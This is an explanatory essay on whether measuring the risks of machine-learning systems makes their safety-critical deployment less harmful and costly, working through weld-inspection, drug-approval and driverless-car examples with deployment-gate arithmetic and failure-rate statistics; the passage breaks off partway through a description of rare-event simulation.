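# Would quantifying the risks of machine learning make its safety-critical use less harmful and less costly?

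## The claim and the conditions it depends on

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. In supervised learning, a common form, people label inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until the program makes few errors on those examples. This procedure doesn't guarantee equally few errors on later inputs. The lack of a guarantee matters much more for an aircraft, a ventilator or a reactor than for a film recommender, because those systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can injure people or damage property or the environment.

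A recurring claim in AI policy is that if the people responsible measured the risks of machine-learning systems precisely, they would use only sufficiently safe systems in safety-critical work, which would reduce both harm and economic loss. This argument rests on several premises, most of which are factual claims that could be false.

### Risk and deployment gates, in the case of a weld

Welds hold together pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels, and a flaw in one can grow until the structure fails. Builders therefore X-ray some or all of the welds in a critical structure, and an inspector may spend minutes on each image looking for cracks, gas pores, or places where the weld metal did not reach the full depth of the joint. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained software to sort such X-rays by type of defect and asked when a builder would do better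 to rely on it than on the inspector. The software may report a crack in a sound weld, so that somebody pays for a needless repair, or it may miss a real crack, in which case the vessel may later leak or rupture.

Risk, in the engineer's sense, is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 weld in 50 has a crack, that the software passes 3 in every 100 cracked welds as sound, that 1 in 10 of those welds eventually fails, and that a failure costs £100,000. The term for missed cracks in the sum is then 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 × £100,000, or £6 per weld. Only the 3 in 100 describes the software. The other numbers depend on the welders, the steel and what is near the vessel, so the same program carries a different risk at each site, and a high score on a test set does not by itself establish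 the risk. Di Francesco and colleagues also counted the money spent on needless repairs, so their sum covers economic loss as well as harm.

Engineers use models, data and expert judgement to estimate how often accidents will happen and what their consequences will be. They call this quantitative risk assessment, or probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power. A deployment gate is a rule that allows a system into service only if its estimated risk does not exceed a set level, the acceptance threshold. The natural comparison is with the baseline, which is what would happen without the system. For welds, the baseline is manual inspection. A gate makes a false acceptance when it admits a system worse than the baseline, and a false rejection when it holds back a better one.

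Not every gate uses a risk figure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models often use a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, as a proxy for a risk they have not measured. In many older industries, the developer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case may include risk figures, along with much other material.

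### Five conditions

Set out in full, the claim needs the following to be true.

1. Analysts can estimate the risk of each candidate system accurately enough.
2. Whoever sets the acceptance threshold chooses it well.
3. The people who decide on deployment follow the estimate.
4. The systems that pass the gate are safer than the baseline.
5. The measuring costs less than the losses it prevents.

"Accurately enough" is a weaker requirement than "precisely". If the threshold is £10 per weld and the true risk is £6, an estimate that is a third too high or too low still leads to the right decision, but an estimate of double the true risk leads to the rejection of a good system. Much of the difficulty in estimating risk comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. If the test images all came from one X-ray machine and one grade of steel,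 the figure of 3 in 100 may not hold at the next site.

The threshold reflects how much risk a society will tolerate, so measurement cannot supply it. That tolerance varies with the activity. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, contrasted hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles with tens in commercial aircraft. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under it, a firm must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Di Francesco and colleagues proposed applying ALARP to machine-learning models.

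They also observed that a model creates risk only where its outputs inform a decision; an unreliable classifier that nobody consults costs only the money spent developing it. Similarly, a risk estimate prevents no harm if a site manager who is behind schedule can approve the software regardless of the estimate.

The fourth condition would follow from the first three if the threshold equalled the risk of the baseline. But a regulator may base the threshold on something else, and the baseline may be measured as poorly as the software. In their own comparison, Di Francesco and colleagues assumed an inspector who never errs. They called this unrealistic but chose it because it was the hardest test for the software. A comparison with inspectors a builder can hire would also require those inspectors' error rates.

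The last condition concerns money more than injury. A gate could reduce accidents and still raise total costs if the tests cost more than the accidents they prevent. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected saving from making a decision after a further measurement instead of before it. A test is worth buying only if it costs less than this expected saving.

### Less harm than what?

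The claim that harm would fall needs a comparison. It can mean less harm than if the same systems were used with no gate, or less than if nobody deployed them at all. Advocates of risk measurement can easily switch between these meanings, but evidence for the first does not necessarily support the second.

Suppose five building sites have the same number of cracked welds, and each is offered a different product. The products miss 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 of every 100 cracks. A site whose product fails the gate keeps its inspectors. To favor the claim as much as possible, we assume that all the estimates are exact and every manager obeys the gate. The last three columns show the average number of cracks missed per 100 under these assumptions.

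| Inspectors miss | Gate admits products that miss at most | No software anywhere | Software everywhere, no gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

In the top row, the claim is true on the first reading, because the gate cuts missed cracks by more than half compared with ungated use. But the sites would have missed even fewer without any software, because two of the three products that pass the gate are worse than the inspectors. Lowering the threshold to the inspectors' own miss rate, as in the middle row, makes both readings true. In the bottom row, the inspectors are poor and the gate is strict. Gated deployment there misses considerably fewer cracks than no deployment but more than ungated deployment, because the gate blocks two products that would have done better than the inspectors.

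Neither reading implies the other, even with perfect measurement. A record of dangerous products stopped at the gate is evidence against ungated deployment, but it doesn't show that harm fell below its earlier level. Showing that requires comparing the admitted systems with the human inspectors, drivers or doctors who did the work before. The comparison a policymaker should care about depends on the realistic alternative, which is ungated use where firms already sell the product freely and no deployment where the law forbids it.

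### Who makes the argument

Much of the argument can rest on a definition from Varshney and Alemzadeh. Drawing on a general account of safety in engineering, they defined the safety of a machine-learning system as the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, where the unwanted outcomes are severe enough to count as harms. By risk they mean expected cost when the outcome is unknown but the probability of each possible outcome is known. Under epistemic uncertainty, some or all of those probabilities are unknown too. They acknowledged that some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty, but they kept the distinction.

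Their complaint was with the way machine learning ordinarily proceeds. A learning algorithm looks for a program h that makes the average error on m training examples small:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here h(x) is the program's answer to an input x, y is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the distance between them. Textbooks call this average "empirical risk", but L measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. Unless someone designs L to account for harm, a missed crack and a false alarm may get the same penalty. The examples may also come from conditions that differ from those in which the system is used, or include very few inputs from whole regions of the possible range. And because a system in use handles a finite number of cases, its users' actual losses can be well above the long-run average.

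Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore only partly support the claim. A gate based only on estimated risk covers half of safety as they define it, and several of their remedies for the other half need no risk figure, such as using models that people can interpret, excluding inputs with no causal bearing on the answer, and handing unusual cases to a person. They did not think all software needs this treatment. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), a precursor to their paper, had already separated predictions that support consequential decisions about people's lives from low-stakes predictions made in bulk.

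The fullest recent statement from the engineering side is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine convened. The committee considered only physical harm, excluded chatbots, and relied on knowledge as of the end of 2024. By its definition, engineers achieve safety when a system's risk is below the risk that society tolerates. It warned that setting the tolerable level too high harms safety, while setting it too low harms innovation. In its research agenda, the committee proposed public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and assign a severity to each. Developers would then train a component until its risk fell below a stated tolerance across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs.

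The same committee gave the strongest reasons to doubt that this will be easy. Its leading finding was that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which practitioners must reconcile before the technology can deliver its expected benefits. Engineers test a conventional component against a written specification, but the specification for a learned component is its training examples, which never cover every case. Two committee members described the difference between the fields in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers focus on average accuracy and safety engineers on the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until it performs safely, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that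 works everywhere. This difference matters for the first condition because a probability of failure presupposes a stated range of circumstances, which a model meant for all environments lacks.

The National Academies committee also gave the best image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, as 97.0 percent, and a common requirement for safety-critical systems as one error in a billion. The two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million. This is not a ratio of risks, because misnaming an object in a photograph hurts nobody, and the requirement applies to a whole system, in which radar can detect what the camera misses. The committee looked to such safeguards to close the gap. A component's score therefore cannot be used as a measure of the system's risk.

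People who build tools for estimating risk come closest to making the claim outright. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate how often a simulated system fails. In the paper's statement of broader impact, Sinha and colleagues reasoned that because safety-critical systems can injure or kill, better tools for risk estimation could do a lot of good. If regulators adopted theirs widely, they wrote, it "would enable rational decisions" about autonomous systems before anyone's life was at stake. They cited the view that withholding driverless cars becomes morally wrong once the cars outperform people, and offered their method as a way to tell when that happens. Their argument requires a comparison with the baseline of human driving, and it assumes that regulators will act on the estimate. As the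 method's inventors, they have an obvious interest in predicting its benefits, though they also warned in the same statement that a gap between simulated and real conditions could cause overconfidence.

More cautious versions of the claim are common. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) calls on companies and regulators to manage the risks of proposed systems before they harm people, and *When to Trust AI* (2023) calls for assurance techniques that would reduce harm from avoidable failures. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started its Safeguarded AI programme in the hope of obtaining quantitative safety guarantees.

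### Unreliability and cost

Critics object that the figures are unreliable. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as open problems how to identify every event that matters, how to estimate the probability and harm of each, and how to carry a probability over from a data set to the real environment. The National Academies committee found that some assumptions behind a learned component, especially those about how it will recognise the unfamiliar, cannot be checked before deployment. A wrong figure may also be worse than none, since it gives people a reason to be less careful. The impact statement of *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in safety-critical work, warns of "false assurance" if anyone deploys the design before solving its open problems.

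The other objection is expense. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, called estimating failure probability a critical step in developing autonomous systems, and noted that running the system and counting failures is often impractical because failures are so rare. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) points out that such counts have a large relative error. Simulation can make each trial cheaper, but the National Academies committee also wanted a separate team to verify every learned component on its own data, and both the team and the data cost money. Delaying the software's use also does harm if the software is better than the inspectors.

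The two objections are connected, because the usual way to improve an unreliable estimate is to test more. As Sinha and colleagues pointed out, the better a system performs, the harder it is to estimate its failure rate with confidence. Testers can find a failure that happens once in a hundred runs within an afternoon, but they may never see one that happens once in a hundred million, even after all the testing they can afford.

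## When a deployment gate lowers expected losses

No affordable test is perfect, so a regulator needs to know how many mistakes a gate can make before it does more harm than good. Suppose developers offer 100 systems for the same job. Sixty are safe and would cause 5 units of harm each, and forty are unsafe and would cause 20 each. If a system is not deployed, the baseline causes 10 units instead. A unit can stand for money, injuries, or any combination the regulator is willing to add together.

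Deploying all 100 systems causes 60 × 5 + 40 × 20 = 1,100 units of harm, and deploying none causes 1,000. A perfect gate would admit the sixty safe systems and leave the baseline in place of the other forty, for a total of 700. A real gate passes some share s of the safe systems and some share u of the unsafe ones. Each safe system it passes saves 5 units and each unsafe one adds 10, so the total is

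1,000 − 300s + 400u

and the gate beats deploying none only if 3s exceeds 4u.

| Policy | Safe systems passed (s) | Unsafe systems passed (u) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy none | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Deploy all | 1 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Perfect gate | 1 | 0 | 700 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,050 |
| Strict gate | 0.6 | 0.05 | 840 |
| Moderate gate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 810 |
| Lenient gate | 0.98 | 0.45 | 886 |

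If deploying a pool of systems would on average do more harm than good, even deciding by coin toss is better than deploying them all, because it keeps about half of them out of use, but it is worse than deploying none.

The strict, moderate and lenient gates could be one test with three thresholds. Moving from strict to moderate admits 18 more safe systems and 6 more unsafe ones, which gains 90 units and loses 60. Moving from moderate to lenient gains 24 units and loses 100. The best threshold therefore depends on how the loss from admitting an unsafe system compares with the loss from rejecting a safe one, as well as on the quality of the test.

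Without any test, the regulator's best choice is to deploy nothing, with an expected loss of 1,000 units. The moderate gate lowers that loss by 190 units. Since all 100 systems need testing, the test's information is worth 1.9 units per system, and assessment should cost no more than that. A perfect test would be worth 3 units per system, which is the most anyone should pay for any test.

These values depend on how many systems in the pool are safe. With s = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the gate beats deploying nothing only if at least 31 of the 100 systems are safe, and it beats deploying everything only if no more than 94 are. The gate adds the most value, about 2.3 units per system, when two thirds of the systems are safe. At that point, a regulator without a test would have no reason to prefer deploying all of them to deploying none, so the test result has the most influence on the decision.

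The gate also affects who applies. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) modelled a regulator who announces a standard of statistical evidence and a developer who privately knows how well its product works. The developer pays for a trial and earns revenue only if the regulator approves the product, so it applies only if the expected revenue covers the cost. They proved that under every standard, developers whose products fall below some level of quality don't apply, and that loosening the standard lowers that level. A more lenient gate would therefore attract worse products and also approve more of the bad ones. A strict gate can deter developers of good products with small markets, and they counted those missing applications among the regulator's errors.

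### Approved systems are riskier than they look

A regulator who judges the gate by adding up the estimated risks of the systems that passed will usually overstate its benefit. The moderate gate passes 54 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones. If the regulator takes all 62 to be safe, total harm seems to be 62 × 5 + 38 × 10 = 690, which is lower than even a perfect gate could achieve. The true total is 810, so the saving is 190 instead of 310.

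Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the best estimate should be expected to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the best estimate favors options whose estimates are too favorable. In their example, which the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options have the same true value, and their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option that looks best appears, on average, 0.85 better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their simulation results, confirmed that this overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

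One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of its pool. Suppose that true risks average 11, and that true risks and estimation errors follow bell curves of equal width. The best guess for a system's true risk is then halfway between its estimate and 11. A system with an estimate of 9.5 looks better than a baseline of 10, but its expected risk is 10.25, so it is probably worse. A regulator who applied this correction would approve only systems with estimates below 9. Retesting the approved systems on fresh data also removes the bias from their error rates.

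Fresh data alone cannot establish a benefit that depends on what would have happened under other decisions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated those gains by using a model to predict outcomes that nobody had observed. They tested this method by simulating the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could beat random assignment, and the method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Using separate models to choose and evaluate placements did not solve the problem, because both models can make the same systematic errors, and the chosen placements are the ones those errors make look best.

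Bastani and colleagues recommended against such model-based evaluation. If past decisions were made at random, an analyst can instead use the cases where the random decision matched the new rule's. For the weld software, this problem doesn't affect the measured error rate, since testers know the right answer for each X-ray. It could affect a claim about how many leaks the software would have prevented.

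The gate model also assumes that approval doesn't change the amount of use. If use of the 62 approved systems grows by a share g, and harm grows in proportion, the total becomes 810 + 430g. The total exceeds 1,000 if use grows by more than about 44 percent, even though the approved systems are still safer on average than the baseline.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the extra use replaces. An extra car journey creates a new risk, though the traveller presumably benefits from it. An extra weld inspection may cover a weld that would otherwise go uninspected. Di Francesco and colleagues reported that the required share of X-rayed welds in storage tanks ranges from 1 to 100 percent, so cheaper inspection could lead builders to check more welds and reduce harm.

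### The weld study as a gate

The same study put test results and assumed costs into a gate calculation. Its risk formula is the usual sum of probabilities times costs, with each probability split in two:

R = Σₛ Σₒ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

where s is the true state of the weld, o is the software's answer, and I is the cost of acting on that answer. Di Francesco and colleagues compared three strategies. In manual inspection, a perfect inspector reads every X-ray. In the automated strategy, the builder repairs whatever the software reports. The hybrid strategy sends an X-ray to the inspector only if the software reports a crack or a lack of penetration (weld metal that stops short of the full depth).

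Manual inspection costs £350 per X-ray. Repairs cost £1,000 for a crack, £3,000 for a lack of penetration and £500 for porosity (gas pores). Failures range from leaks at around £50,000 to much rarer and costlier ruptures. We calculate that the assumed distribution of failure costs has a mean of £97,500. An unrepaired lack of penetration incurs the full amount, a crack half of it and porosity a tenth.

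On 246 test X-rays, the software gave the right answer 231 times. It passed 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound, along with 7 of the 45 porous welds, but none of the 60 that lacked penetration. It also flagged 5 of the 77 sound welds as defective. The study's expected costs per X-ray follow.

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
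| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The software saves money on sound welds and loses it on defective ones, so the best choice depends on the share of welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid strategy becomes cheaper than manual inspection once about 84.5 percent of welds are sound. The break-even is 82.4 percent if all the defects are porosity and 87.2 percent if they are all cracks. The porosity costs used here are somewhat higher than the published test counts imply. We calculate about £2,150 and £2,030 from those counts, which would lower the 84.5 percent break-even to about 83.8 percent.

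A deployment gate that minimises expected cost can approve a system that causes more failures, as long as the system saves enough on inspection. For 1,000 welds, 20 of them cracked, we calculate from the study's figures that manual inspection and repair would cost about £370,000 and the hybrid strategy about £112,000, including the expected cost of failures. But the hybrid strategy would miss about one crack, while manual inspection, which is assumed to be perfect, would miss none. A builder who wants fewer failures as well as lower costs has to set a separate limit on missed defects.

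Real inspectors miss defects. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) describes how the chance of finding a flaw of a given size varies with the flaw's other characteristics and the inspection conditions. The conventional average hides this variation, and some statisticians recommend a figure from the lower end of the range when safety is at stake. In the weld study, we calculate that an inspector who missed more than about 1 in 80 penetration defects would cost more than the software on those welds.

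### How the prior affects the result

For welds that lack penetration, automated inspection costs more than manual inspection only because the calculation includes errors that never occurred in testing. The software identified this defect correctly in all 60 test X-rays. Di Francesco and colleagues combined these results with a uniform prior, a starting assumption about the error rates that works like adding one imaginary X-ray for each of the software's four possible answers. The counts become 1 "sound", 1 "crack", 1 "porosity" and 61 correct, out of 64. The estimated rate of misses, where the software calls a defective weld "sound", is therefore 1 in 64. At £97,500 per miss, this adds about £1,520 to the cost of each weld, which is more than the £1,150 difference between automated and manual inspection.

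The following steps are our own. Let a be the number of imaginary X-rays per answer, so that the total is 60 + 4a. If the software reports the wrong defect, the builder pays for both repairs. The contributions to the expected cost are:

- missed defect: £97,500 × a / (60 + 4a)
- reported as a crack: £4,000 × a / (60 + 4a)
- reported as porosity: £3,500 × a / (60 + 4a)
- correct report: £3,000 × (60 + a) / (60 + 4a)

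They add up to (180,000 + 108,000a) / (60 + 4a). With a = 1 this is £4,500, close to the published £4,502. It equals the £3,350 cost of manual inspection when 94,600a = 21,000, which makes a about 0.222. With any smaller prior weight, automation is cheaper for this defect.

Statisticians often use a = 0.5, which gives a cost of £3,774 and still favors the inspector. With a = 0.25 the cost is £3,393, nearly a tie, and with a = 0.1 it is £3,159, which favors automation. The test results can't show which value of a is right. Automation is cheaper if the software misses fewer than about 1 in 270 of these defects, but sixty X-rays are too few to establish that, since a standard 95 percent bound on sixty flawless trials allows a miss rate of nearly 1 in 20. Under the uniform prior, the software would need 271 flawless results on such welds for automation to be cheaper.

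The results for cracks and porosity depend much less on the prior, because the software missed some of those defects. Even if the prior is given no weight, automation would cost about £2,490 per cracked weld, compared with £1,350 for manual inspection, and about £2,010 per porous weld, compared with £850.

### Paying for more tests

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated the value of information from further verification, assuming it would tell the builder the exact values of the uncertain quantities. For sound welds the value was zero, because no plausible result would change the choice of strategy. It was highest for welds with lack of penetration, because the strategies' costs are close together and better knowledge could change their order. For 100 X-rays of welds with this defect, the information would be worth at most £5,107.

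That figure appears too high for a test of the software alone. With the uniform prior, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the true error rates make automation cheaper, by an average of about £170 per X-ray when they do. The expected saving is therefore about £33 per X-ray, or £3,300 per hundred. We can reproduce the published figure only by assuming that the builder also learns in advance whether a failure would be a cheap leak or an expensive rupture, which testing the software cannot reveal.

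The study's rule for when to stop verifying a model is more lenient than the British regulator's test. Di Francesco and colleagues consider a model's risk to meet the ALARP principle once further verification would cost more than it saves. Three of them are affiliated with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain. But under HSE's own test, a firm can decline a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely larger. The test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, points out that this was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the current health and safety statute.

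A stricter rule would change the answer for welds. If a builder counted every pound of failure cost as three to allow for gross disproportion, we calculate that the hybrid strategy would need at least 94 to 95 percent of welds to be sound to be the better choice. Automation would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 830 penetration defects.

### Choosing a threshold for drugs

Unlike the builder, who can look up the price of a repair, a drug regulator has to weigh the harm of approving useless drugs with side effects against the harm of rejecting useful ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. Under the conventional standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck.

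Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working-paper version of the same title, assumed that a drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing and has side effects, and that the two are equally likely. They put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, from US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting a useful drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculated as

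(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it also exposes more participants to a drug that may be useless and delays a useful one for everybody, so the model charges for both. It then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. For a given trial size, the best pass mark is

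d/2 − ln(r)/d

Here d is the number of standard errors by which a working drug shifts the average trial result, and r is the harm of a wrong rejection divided by the harm of a wrong approval. If the two errors are equally bad, the pass mark lies halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and a working one. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10 and d about 2.8, so the pass mark falls to about 0.6 standard errors, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would then pass 27.9 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, where a wrong approval is the worse error, a useless drug would pass 1.2 percent of the time. In the published version, Isakov and colleagues gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

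The looser standard still requires a big trial. In the model, a pancreatic cancer trial needs 1,027 patients in each arm, enough for nearly 99 percent of drugs that work to pass.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, praises the analysis and argues that the FDA is far too conservative. That is true for pancreatic cancer, but by the same calculations the FDA is too lenient for prostate cancer and diabetes. The commentary's account of the regulator's motives applies to deployment gates generally. Newspapers report on the victims of a bad approval, while nobody can identify the patients whom a rejected drug would have saved. A regulator who is blamed only for bad approvals has a reason to set the threshold too strictly.

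The optimal thresholds depend heavily on the assumed share of drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo reported that raising this share from 50 to 60 percent for pancreatic cancer would raise the optimal threshold from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so more than half of ineffective drugs would pass. They took this as a reason for the FDA to use what it knows about each class of drug, but it is also a reason to distrust any single threshold from the model. They used a single figure for side effects, 0.07, for everything from mild drugs to highly toxic ones, although they noted that data from earlier trials could refine it.

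The share of working drugs could also change when the threshold does. If a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, a company profits on average from testing it only if approval is worth more than $400 million. If the chance of passing is 27.9 percent, $36 million is enough. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calculates the expected value of submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of FDA practice. Such analyses don't always favor a stricter standard. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a looser one in one case, and Hossain and colleagues found that the common 5 percent threshold fits typical revenues in three categories of drugs fairly well.

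### The cost of waiting for better cars

A strict gate delays good systems while their developers improve them. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the US research organisation RAND, describes an attempt to estimate how many deaths such a delay would cause. The the underlying study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. It runs 500 scenarios that vary how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much travel changes, and how safe ordinary cars become.

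In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths, according to the RAND report's abstract.

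Much of this result follows from the assumptions. A car that is safer than the average driver starts saving lives at once, unless it adds a great deal of travel, and Kalra and Groves also assumed that wide use makes the cars improve faster. Early release could therefore hardly do worse than waiting in the long run. In the two scenarios above, the head start seems to matter more than the faster improvement, since the cars kept off the market become nearly perfect only five years later than those released early. Most of the difference comes from the twenty years in which nobody could buy one. RAND describes the underlying model as a way to explore a user's assumptions. The model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve.

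Kalra said that the right threshold for releasing the cars probably lies between slightly better than people and nearly perfect, because a crash might provoke a backlash that stopped the industry. By a rough estimate from the two scenarios, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47 percent. This estimate assumes that a backlash would reduce the lives saved to zero and that later release would carry no such danger. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argued that public trust will require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as people expect conventional ones to be. A car 10 percent better than the average driver might or might not meet that standard.

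RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which was peer reviewed. A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes the cars' safety is known. A 10 percent margin leaves little room for error, and if regulators choose cars with good safety estimates, some of those cars will be less safe than estimated. Kalra and Groves pointed out that in 2017 there was no accepted method for determining whether a car was safer than a human driver.

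## How a risk figure is obtained and what it assumes

When testers count dangerous failures, the count is usually zero, but that doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero.

### Testing alone

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, so statisticians rule out every p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

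(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so with 95 percent confidence

p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

The earlier bound of nearly 1 in 20 for sixty flawless X-rays comes from this rule. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula, along with failure rates that would permit large-scale use of various machines. For robots that handle items, the rate is one failure per 10,000 items. Under the rule, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 attempts without a failure, which a robot handling one item every ten seconds could finish in three and a half days.

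For aircraft, the rate is one failure per billion flight hours. The same rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a software update arguably restarts the count, since the earlier hours tested a different program. The test also rejects some good systems, because one that is ten times safer than required still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours.

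*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses arithmetic of this kind to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also considers other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concludes that adding it to testing is still not enough to establish that reliability.

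Road deaths are more frequent than one per billion hours but still rare per mile. In the United States, a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Rounding that rate down to one, a driverless car needs 300 million miles without a death before testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than ordinary traffic. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that a hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

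Showing that a car is 10 percent safer, as in the early-release scenario of Kalra and Groves, takes far longer. Testers must distinguish 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.0. Over m hundred million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.9m, with a margin of error of about 1.645 × √(0.9m). That margin has to be smaller than 0.1m, the difference between the two expected death counts, so m must be at least about 244. The test would take some 24 billion miles, or more than a thousand years for the same hundred cars. Minor crashes are much more common, so a test that counts them needs fewer miles, but it measures a different harm.

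Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and other reliability researchers later developed, lets them use that knowledge while assuming the worst about everything else. Let c be their confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most r. After n clean miles, their confidence that the rate is no higher than some limit b is at least

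c(1 − r)ⁿ / [c(1 − r)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a car causes at most one death per billion miles, and they want to be 95 percent sure that it causes at most one per 100 million. We calculate that they need 83 million miles without a death, compared with 300 million under the simple rule. If they start out only 50 percent sure, they need 327 million. The saving comes from their initial confidence, and confirming the one-per-billion rate by testing alone would take 3 billion miles without a death.

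### Searching a simulator for failures

Simulation also requires many trials to estimate a small failure probability if the analyst picks them at random. If the failure probability is p, an estimate from N random runs has a relative squared error of (1 − p)/(pN). To estimate the probability of a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs to within about 10 percent, an analyst needs 10 million runs. Rare-event simulation instead uses most of its runs on conditions close to failure, then corrects the estimate for that selection.

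The neural bridge sampling of Sinha and colleagues is one such method. The user supplies a probability distribution for the conditions the system will face, such as gusts of wind, and a score f(x) that is higher the more safely run x goes. A run counts as a failure if its score is at or below a limit γ. Failures have a weight of 1, and a safe run has the weight

exp(−β × (f(x) − γ))

When β is zero, all runs have the same weight. As β grows, safe runs lose weight, and those furthest from failure lose it fastest.

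1. Draw a set of conditions from the user's distribution and simulate each one.
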